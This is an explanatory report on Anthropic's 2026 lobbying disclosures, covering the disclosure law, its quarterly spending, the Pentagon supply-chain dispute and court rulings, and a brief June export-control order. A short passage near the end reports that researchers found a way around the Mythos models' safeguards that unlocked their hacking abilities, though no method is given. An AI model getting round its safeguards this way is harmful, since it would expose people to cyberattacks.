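# Anthropic's federal lobbying disclosures in 2026

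## What a federal lobbying report records and what it omits

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying the US federal government from January to March 2026 and $1.97 million from April to June. The first figure is from the report that Anthropic (2026) filed with Congress on 20 April. The second is from Quartz (2026), which cites CNBC and puts the increase at 26 percent. The half-year total of $3.53 million is more than the company spent in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

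These sums are public because the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires paid lobbyists and their employers to register with Congress and report on their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* describes how Congress amended the law in 2007 to require additional and more frequent disclosures. Filers now report every three months. The Clerk of the House of Representatives and the Secretary of the Senate collect the filings and put them online. Their joint manual, *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), explains how they interpret the statute but lacks the force of law.

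### Who has to register, and what counts as lobbying

A company that lobbies on its own behalf must register if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Registration is due 45 days after the lobbyist takes on the job or makes a second contact with an official, whichever comes first.

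One such registration is *Lobbying Registration* (2025), filed by the Washington firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid for its new client, Anthropic. It took effect on 17 December 2025, and the firm signed it 30 days later. The form names four lobbyists, lists past government posts for two of them, and describes the expected work in one line: "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence."

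Federal disclosure rules define a "lobbyist" narrowly, as a person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one client's account. One spends 15 percent of her time on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent but talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, even if the client pays it more than $3,500.

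A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a "covered official" on a client's behalf about matters such as federal legislation, rules or programs. In Congress, the covered officials are the members and the staff who work for them, for committees and for the leadership. In the executive branch, they are the president and vice president, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, holders of the most senior appointed posts, generals and admirals, and a class of political appointees known as Schedule C employees. Most career civil servants are not covered. Some messages to covered officials do not count as lobbying contacts, such as a request for a meeting that does not try to influence the official or a technical exchange that an existing government contract requires, but a pitch for a new contract does count.

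Lobbying activity includes lobbying contacts, the planning, research and other background work intended to support them, and coordination with other lobbyists. A company must report the cost of all its lobbying activity, including the time of employees who are not lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington to see a covered defense official about a contract, the company must count the plane ticket, a share of the executive's salary, and the research assistant's pay for the hours spent writing the talking points.

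### The quarterly report, line by line

Reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends, on 20 April, 20 July, 20 October and 20 January, or on the next business day if the date falls on a weekend or holiday. The Clerk and the Secretary cannot grant extensions. Anthropic waited until the due date to file its two reports covering the first half of 2026. It submitted the January to March report at 8:55 p.m. that day, and Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June was signed at 8:52 p.m. on 20 July.

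The table gives the lines that carry the substance, with Anthropic's entries for January to March.

| Line | What the filer enters | Anthropic, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 13 | Lobbying income (outside firms) or lobbying expenses (organizations with in-house lobbyists, who are their own employees) | Expenses of $1,560,000 |
| 14 | Accounting method | A |
| 15 | Issue code, a three-letter label for a broad subject | CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology), DEF (defense) |
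| 16 | Specific issues, with bill numbers | For example, S. 4046, the Economy of the Future Commission Act |
| 17 | Chambers of Congress and federal agencies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office |
| 18 | Lobbyists active on the issue, with past government posts for new names | Seven people, three of them new |
| 19 | Interest of any foreign entity | None |

Lines 15 to 19 repeat on a new page for each issue code. Most of the other lines record addresses, corrections to earlier filings, changes to the registration, and any lobbyist's convictions for bribery, fraud and similar offenses.

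The sum on line 13 is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The law sets no special bookkeeping rules, but a company must have a reasonable system and follow it in good faith. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate give two examples. A company may ask its professional staff to track the share of their time they spend lobbying and apply the average to its budget, or it may report the entire cost of its Washington office plus any lobbying it pays for elsewhere. These methods could produce rather different totals for the same work, and the form doesn't show which one a company used. A difference of a few percent between two companies' totals may therefore mean very little.

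Line 14 shows which definition of lobbying the filer used to calculate its total. Method A uses the LDA's definition, while Methods B and C use definitions from the tax code. Method B is open to charities and other nonprofits that report lobbying costs under section 6033(b)(8), and Method C to businesses and trade associations subject to section 162(e). The tax definitions include lobbying of state and local officials and "grassroots" appeals that urge the public to contact their representatives, and filers who use them may not subtract those costs. They also cover fewer officials in the federal executive branch. A company that chooses B or C must use it for every report in a calendar year, so Anthropic could not switch before 2027 because it filed under A in April. Its totals should therefore exclude state and grassroots spending, which a Method C filer's totals may include.

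A bill number alone is not enough on line 16. The Clerk and the Secretary point out that many bills are long and that a client may care about one provision, so a reader should be able to learn the specific issue from the report itself. Their model entry for a large spending bill names the relevant title and adds "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". Anthropic's entries vary in how specific they are. For the annual defense authorization bill, the January to March report narrows the subject by mentioning the acceptable use policy of the Department of War (DOW), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. For the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the only explanation is "provisions related to economy of the future".

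On line 18, a filer must list a lobbyist's covered official positions, meaning past posts in Congress or the executive branch, going back 20 years from the date the person first lobbied for the client. This is required only once per client. The January to March report lists these posts for its three new lobbyists, but in the April to June report the column is blank for all seven people, including those three. Anyone checking a lobbyist's background has to go back to the first filing that names the person.

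### Why adding the outside firms' reports counts money twice

A company with its own lobbyists often also hires outside firms, and each firm files a separate report of what the company paid it. Adding these fees to the company's own figure would count them twice, because that figure already includes them. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate have consistently read the law to require that a company report all of its lobbying expenses, "including all payments to retained lobby firms", whether or not the firms file their own reports. They add that the company's total should logically exceed what any one of its firms reports.

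An invented company, Larkspur AI, spends $400,000 in one quarter on the salaries, travel and office costs of its own lobbying, and pays two outside firms $60,000 and $40,000. Larkspur reports the full $500,000, and the firms report $60,000 and $40,000. Adding up the three filings gives $600,000, which counts the firms' $100,000 in fees twice.

If a trade association spends part of its dues on lobbying, a member company must also include that part of its own dues in its total, and the association's report covers the same money again. Outside lobbyists' names appear only in their own firms' filings, so a full list of the people lobbying for a company requires reading every firm's report.

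Published totals for Anthropic's lobbying spending differ. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025, while the company's own report gives $840,000. The higher figure could include outside firms' fees.

### What the form has no line for

The largest omission is the position a company took. Listing a bill shows that the company's lobbyists worked on it, but the entry would look the same whether Anthropic supported the bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed. A company also does not have to disclose any text it proposed.

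Lobbying reports also don't break down spending by bill or subject. The April to June report has pages for seven issue codes but gives only one total for all of them. Its computer-industry and science pages list the same 25 entries, so how often a bill appears doesn't indicate how much Anthropic lobbied on it.

The reports do not name the officials contacted. Line 17 gives only the chamber or agency, so "U.S. Senate" could mean one junior aide or fifty senators. The rules on covered officials also leave some contacts out. Both of Anthropic's reports for the first half of 2026 list Pentagon procurement as a subject, but neither lists the Pentagon among the offices contacted. The company may have raised the subject only with Congress and the White House, or it may also have had contacts with the Pentagon that it did not have to report, such as talks with career officials or exchanges that a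 contract required.

Several ways of influencing policy fall outside the quarterly total altogether, at least under Method A:

- Lobbying of state legislatures and governors. Work by state-level staff counts only where it supports federal lobbying.
- Lawsuits. Judges are not covered officials, so arguing a case against a federal agency is not a lobbying contact.
- Advertising to the public. If a company draws up a campaign urging citizens to contact their representatives as part of a federal lobbying plan, the cost of producing the plan counts and the media fees do not.
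- Political donations. Companies and their lobbyists disclose some of these in a separate half-yearly report, which for January to June 2026 was due on 30 July, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026). It covers gifts to federal candidates, their leadership committees and the parties, along with certain payments that honor officials, but generally not money for independent political groups.

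### Enforcement and audits

The Clerk and the Secretary check filings and write to anyone whose report is missing or defective, but they cannot punish anyone. If a filer does not respond properly within 60 days, they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which can seek a civil fine of up to $200,000 for a knowing violation. A person who breaks the law "knowingly and corruptly" can be imprisoned for up to five years.

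In practice, the office sends reminders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviews compliance every year. In GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), officials reported no civil or criminal enforcement action against any lobbyist in 2025. In February 2026 the office had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals assigned to the law, with prosecutors available as needed. It had received 12,391 referrals for missing quarterly or contribution reports for filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 about 46 percent of those had been resolved by the lobbyist filing. The previous audit, GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), counted 3,566 referrals over ten years for missing quarterly reports alone, about 63 percent of them unresolved. A report filed on time with a poor estimate is much less likely to attract attention than a missing one.

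The reports are fairly reliable. For its 2026 audit, GAO drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025, interviewed the filers and asked for their paperwork. It estimated that filers could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, and that about 2 percent of those were off by $10,000 or more. Filers had full documentation for the issue codes in 87 percent of reports and for the individual lobbyists in 80 percent. The law does not require filers to keep records, so missing paperwork does not prove an error. The weakest item was past government service, which about 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose properly, with a margin of error of nine percentage points.

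It is less clear how far the 94 percent figure applies to a company like Anthropic. Only 11 of the 101 sampled reports came from organizations lobbying for themselves, and Anthropic was not among them. An outside firm can document its income with an invoice, but a company has to estimate what share of its salaries, rent and travel went to lobbying. Its records may confirm the arithmetic without showing that the estimate was sound. GAO also did not look for people who failed to register or test whether filers had disclosed all of their lobbying, because the law does not require it to.

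## From the first registration to March 2026: growth and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's registration to lobby on its own behalf took effect on 19 March 2024, according to the form it filed. The form lists Rachel Appleton, a former Senate Judiciary Committee and Justice Department lawyer, as the contact. She was the company's first in-house lobbyist, as Oprysko reported in *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist* (2024). Anthropic had been paying outside lobbying firms since 2023, and the Washington Examiner puts that year's spending at $210,000. The company filed no expense report of its own for 2023 because it had not yet registered.

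Anthropic's first lobbying subjects were narrow. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements* lists AI safety and governance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, and the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power.

### Nine quarters of spending

The amounts below come from Anthropic's quarterly reports, as compiled by the website Legilist. The last column compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

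| Quarter | Reported expenses | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | $100,000 | |
| April to June 2024 | $150,000 | |
| July to September 2024 | $220,000 | |
| October to December 2024 | $250,000 | |
| January to March 2025 | $360,000 | +260% |
| April to June 2025 | $920,000 | +513% |
| July to September 2025 | $1,010,000 | +359% |
| October to December 2025 | $840,000 | +236% |
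| January to March 2026 | $1,560,000 | +333% |

Anthropic reported spending $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $3.13 million in 2025, more than four times as much. Spending jumped in the spring of 2025, levelled off at about $1 million a quarter and then fell by 17 percent at the end of the year. Because of that dip, spending in early 2026 was 86 percent higher than in the previous quarter but 54 percent higher than the previous high, in July to September 2025.

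Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives a year-on-year increase of 344 percent for January to March 2026. This differs from the table because Axios rounded $1.56 million up to $1.6 million before dividing by $360,000. The reported sums give 333 percent. Those sums are themselves rounded to the nearest $10,000, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 326 to 341 percent, still below 344. Axios calls its figure a "stunning stat", but Anthropic's spending had grown faster in two of the previous three quarters, from a very low base.

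Anthropic first reported $910,000 for April to June 2025 and later amended the figure to $920,000, so adding up all the filings counts that quarter twice. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, seems to have done this. It puts Anthropic's in-house lobbying from March 2024 to September 2025 at $3.92 million. The sums in the table add up to $3.01 million for that period, and including the superseded $910,000 brings them to exactly $3.92 million. Legis1 then adds $1.02 million in outside firms' fees, most of which Anthropic's own reports should already include.

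The measured growth also depends on the starting point. The Washington Examiner reports a 511 percent rise in "monthly" spending over President Donald Trump's second term, but its figures are quarterly and start in early 2024, almost ten months before that term began.

### What the company lobbied on in 2025

Most of the subjects Anthropic disclosed for the second half of 2025 concerned export controls, data centers or research funding. Export controls are US rules that restrict sending chips, software or AI models abroad. According to Legis1, the July to September report listed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Commerce Department regulation on such exports, and an executive order promoting sales of American AI to other countries. It also listed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over some foreign ones for advanced chips.

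Anthropic's lobbying on data centers covered energy policy and an executive order on faster permits. Its lobbying on research covered NIST and the CREATE AI Act, which would put the National AI Research Resource into law.

Anthropic's report for October to December 2025 covers similar topics. It lists "all provisions" of two bills, the GAIN AI Act and the SPEED Act, which deals with permitting. It also lists copyright, education and the annual spending bill that funds the Commerce Department. Anthropic reported contacting the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the Commerce Department. The report has no page for defense and doesn't mention the Pentagon, although Anthropic was already arguing with it about contract terms.

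### Relations with the White House before the dispute

Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed publicly about AI regulation in 2025, most sharply over a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Google supported the proposal, and Anthropic opposed it. The Washington Examiner reports that the Senate left it out of the budget bill it advanced in July and that later attempts also failed.

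In the last quarter of the year, Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, published an essay criticizing people in the industry who dismissed fears about AI. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was stoking fear to get rules that would suit its own business. Amodei, the chief executive, answered with a blog post about the company's work with the administration.

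In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August the company offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. None of this suggests that the government regarded the company as a security threat in 2025, whatever Sacks thought of its politics.

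The October to December lobbying report has no separate entry for the fight over state laws. Anthropic may have included it under "Legislation" or "Policy", which both appear in a longer list.

### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the uncontested facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the policy governing the Pentagon's use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

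In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all such restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industries, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

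Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, a ban that went well beyond Pentagon contracts.

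On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice dated 3 March. The Pentagon relied on two laws, which is why there are two court cases. Section 3252 of title 10 allows it to exclude a supplier from its national security systems because of a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, provides a separate power to exclude suppliers.

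### The case for each side

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that the military would be depending on a "black box" from a hostile company, which might disable the model or change its behavior during an operation. He also objected that Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law does and that the company was using the press to apply pressure during the talks.

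In a later court declaration, Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Anthropic had offered the exception as a concession, so the two sides may have understood the same proposal in opposite ways.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It therefore objects mainly to a supplier setting the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes a more general version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticize the government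 or turn down its business, but that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replies that Claude is not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It says it has never objected to a particular military operation. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, but objects to the use of a law against "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors" to punish an American company for its public statements and its position in contract talks.

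Much of the dispute depends on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon has it, and the California court found no evidence that it could. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. During the case, the government dropped most of its argument about hidden access and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to build its models honestly.

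Other evidence makes the sabotage claim harder to accept. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the Pentagon considered Claude essential. The complaint about control is stronger, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it by switching to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

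### The court cases

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. In the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, known as the D.C. Circuit, it challenged the section 4713 designation.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction against the measures challenged there, and the government appealed. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The appeals judges weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department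 of War*.

The executive branch was divided over Anthropic during these months. *One Government, Two Voices* (Lee and Ramsden, 2026) describes a White House meeting on 17 April at which Amodei discussed Mythos, Anthropic's new model, with the chief of staff and the treasury secretary. On 30 April Hegseth told a Senate committee that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. The next day the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies to use their AI on classified networks.

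The final rulings in the two courts also conflict. On 27 August Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252. She rejected one constitutional claim and some claims against individual agencies, and confirmed that the Pentagon can still choose another AI supplier.

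This did not end the exclusion, because the section 4713 designation was still in force. Michael said in early September Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

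On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant the request. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive branch. At last report, Anthropic had won in California but remained excluded from Pentagon supply chains.

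### The January to March 2026 report

The report that Anthropic filed on 20 April is the first to mention the dispute, and it differs from the previous quarter's report in several other ways.

| | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | $840,000 | $1,560,000 |
| Issue codes | Computer industry, science | Computer industry, science, defense |
| Numbered bills | SPEED Act (H.R.4776), GAIN AI Act (H.R.5885) | KIDS Act (H.R.7757), Economy of the Future Commission Act (S.4046), AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R.6875) |
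| Offices contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce Department | House, Senate, White House Office |
| In-house lobbyists | Five | Seven |

Two of the report's 16 entries name the Department of War. The first covers AI procurement generally, along with "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". The quoted subjects closely match the contract, the designation and the two restrictions in the dispute. The general reference to AI procurement may reflect Trump's order, which had cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies too.

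A separate entry lists "Supply Chain" with "Interconnection" and "Permitting". It is probably about building data centers and connecting them to the power grid, so a keyword search for "supply chain" would return results on two different subjects.

The second entry that names the department covers the annual defense authorization and spending bills for fiscal year 2027 and refers to "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence national security and DOW acceptable use policy". Anthropic was therefore lobbying Congress about its contract terms while it was fighting the designation in court. Congress was already formally involved, since section 3252 requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees when it excludes a supplier, and Hegseth had sent them letters. The entry doesn't show which provisions Anthropic wanted, but given its public position, it presumably wanted limits like its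 own, or at least protection for companies that insist on them.

The three numbered bills deal with children's safety online, the economic effects of AI, and exports of AI chips; none is about the dispute. Anthropic's stated interest in the chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is "export controls and model distillation". Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities, was not on the previous quarter's report.

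The budget entry covers funding for the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI for scientific research. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics produce much of the data on employment and business, so their funding may be connected to the report's entry on AI's effects on the workforce and economy.

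The same budget entry appears on the defense page, although the Census Bureau has no obvious connection to defense. That page repeats 11 of the 16 entries, omitting those on children, health care, user wellbeing, the workforce and the economic commission. Anthropic seems to have copied the list and removed the entries that clearly didn't belong.

Axios connects the record spending to the Pentagon dispute, which is plausible but hard to establish from the report. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, with four weeks of the quarter left, although the argument over contract terms had been going on since the fall. The lobbying team also gained three people, one of whom had worked at the Pentagon until January 2025. Spending had already passed $1 million in July to September 2025, before the dispute became public, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

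The list of offices contacted gives little sign of how much Anthropic and the Pentagon were talking. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails about contract language from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also met Hegseth in person. But the law requires a company to list only the agencies its lobbyists contacted, and neither Amodei nor Heck is among the seven lobbyists on the report.

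## April to June 2026: the $2 million quarter

Anthropic reported on 20 July that it had spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, its highest quarterly total up to then. That was 26 percent more than in January to March and about 2.1 times the $920,000 it spent in the same months of 2025. It was also nearly as much as the $2 million total from the company's first six quarterly reports, which covered early 2024 to June 2025.

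Quartz and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) both take the $1.97 million figure from CNBC, so they count as one source. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, separately supports the figure. It gives $3.53 million for the first half of the year, and subtracting the $1.56 million for January to March leaves $1.97 million.

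Anthropic spent 2.8 times as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, and $400,000 more than in all of 2025. But growth slowed in the second quarter, when spending was 114 percent higher than a year earlier. In each of the five previous quarters, the year-over-year increase had been between 236 and 513 percent. Spending also rose less from the first quarter to the second ($410,000) than it had from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 ($720,000).

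### The figure still cited in September

In September 2026, people were still citing a figure of about $2 million for three months of lobbying by Anthropic. That figure can only refer to April to June, because the July to September quarter had not ended and companies had until 20 October to report on it. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published on 21 October by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, describes the July to September figures as new.

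The September figure was therefore the latest available and rounded fairly, but it covered a period that had ended more than two months earlier. Multiplying it by four also gives a poor estimate of a full year's lobbying spending: about $8 million, whereas Anthropic's reports for the four quarters to June 2026 total $5.38 million.

### More issue codes, and many more bills

The April to June report is much longer than the one before it.

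| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | $1,560,000 | $1,970,000 |
| Issue codes | Computer industry, science, defense | The same three, plus health care, consumer safety, energy and labor |
| Entries on the computer-industry page | 16 | 25 |
| Numbered bills | 3 | 12 |
| Offices contacted | House, Senate, White House Office | The same three, plus the Commerce and Treasury departments |
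| In-house lobbyists | Seven | The same seven |

Anthropic's agenda broadened less than the increase from three issue codes to seven makes it appear. The January to March report already listed health care, energy infrastructure, the workforce and the KIDS Act, a bill on children's online safety, under the codes for the computer industry and science. In July, Anthropic added separate pages for these topics, but every entry on the four new pages also appears on the computer-industry page.

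Most of the real growth came from legislation. Twelve of the 25 entries have no counterpart in the previous report, and ten of those are bills, on subjects including chip exports, military AI and job losses. The other two are "Oversight" and a separate entry for distillation, which Anthropic had previously listed only together with export controls.

New bills in Congress may account for much of this. Each chamber numbers its bills in order of introduction. Of the nine newly listed bills with numbers, six have higher numbers than any bill from the same chamber on the earlier report, so some of them may not have existed in March. The other three are older bills that Anthropic had not listed on its previous report, including the GUARD Act, which it filed under consumer safety.

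Anthropic reworded some entries. It added "Cybersecurity" to its general entry on reliability, infrastructure and national security. It removed the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration and the Bureau of Labor Statistics from the federal budget entry, leaving only the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

The entry for the annual defense authorization bill changed most. In the January to March report, it referred to the Pentagon's acceptable use policy, the subject of the contract dispute. The April to June version dropped that phrase and added export controls and "Defense Production Act reauthorization". Hegseth had threatened in February to use this law against Anthropic, so the company had an interest in how Congress renewed it.

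Anthropic was still lobbying on acceptable use. The phrase remains in its entry on Pentagon procurement and supply-chain risk, which the company repeated word for word. Two newly listed bills on military AI may also have become a better way to pursue the subject than the defense authorization bill.

The filing no longer listed "User Wellbeing" or an entry on supply chains, grid interconnection and permitting. Anthropic's lobbyists could still have covered wellbeing under the two consumer-safety bills, and the power supply for data centers under energy infrastructure, which now had its own page.

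Press summaries of the lobbying subjects can mislead. Quartz and The Next Web each give a single list for Anthropic and OpenAI together, including copyright and cloud computing. Neither subject is in Anthropic's report for the quarter, and Axios attributes both to OpenAI. Axios also describes Anthropic as focusing on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, which are all in the report, but the emphasis is Axios' own.

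### Commerce and Treasury, but not the Pentagon

Anthropic reported contacting the Commerce and Treasury departments as well as Congress and the White House Office. Commerce had been on the report for October to December 2025 but not the one for January to March 2026. Treasury had been on neither.

On the health care, consumer safety and energy pages, Anthropic listed contacts only with the House and Senate, and on the labor page it added the White House Office. Commerce and Treasury appear only on the computer-industry, science and defense pages. If Anthropic filled in the pages carefully, its contacts with the two departments probably concerned export controls, cybersecurity, procurement or defense legislation. But this is weak evidence, because the company often copies long lists from one page to another.

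Commerce administers export controls, which readily explains its listing, but the reason for listing Treasury is less clear. Amodei met with the treasury secretary in April, but he isn't a registered lobbyist, so that meeting alone would not have required Anthropic to list the department. The company's lobbyists may have followed up on the meeting or contacted Treasury about something else.

The April to June report again lists Pentagon procurement as a subject but does not list the Pentagon among the offices contacted. The January to March report also omitted the Pentagon from that list, although Amodei was exchanging emails with a Pentagon under secretary at the time, so its absence does not mean that the two sides weren't talking.

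The omission also doesn't suggest that Anthropic had dropped the matter. Congress writes procurement law and the White House can overrule the Pentagon, so both were natural places to take a complaint about the Pentagon. By April the dispute was also before two federal courts, and Anthropic may have left direct dealings with the Pentagon to its executives and lawyers.

### The June export-control order

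On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, and shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

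The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced AI. The order was also a sharp change of direction, because ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government over new models.

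The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it. Anthropic said the letter cited national security. According to press reports summarized by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

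Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That doesn't necessarily contradict the government's concern, because the same weakness matters more in a model that is better at hacking.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license for a particular activity. Just Security notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the use of export-control law as unprecedented.

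Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations allow it to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several problems with this use of the law:

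- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule covered only model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- The letter treated remote use of a model as an export. Commerce had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website.
- Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that legislators thought it did not already have that power.
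- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. It objects mostly to the order's reach, and those objections are strong. Concern about Chinese or Russian intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a license for a Canadian customer or an Anthropic engineer from France.

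Axios describes "a scramble to negotiate" after the models went offline. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

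The order lasted 18 days. Commerce ended the restrictions altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards and planned to restore access the next day.

By then Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The end of the restrictions probably left the court with little to decide, so the case may not settle whether Commerce can control access to an AI model in this way.

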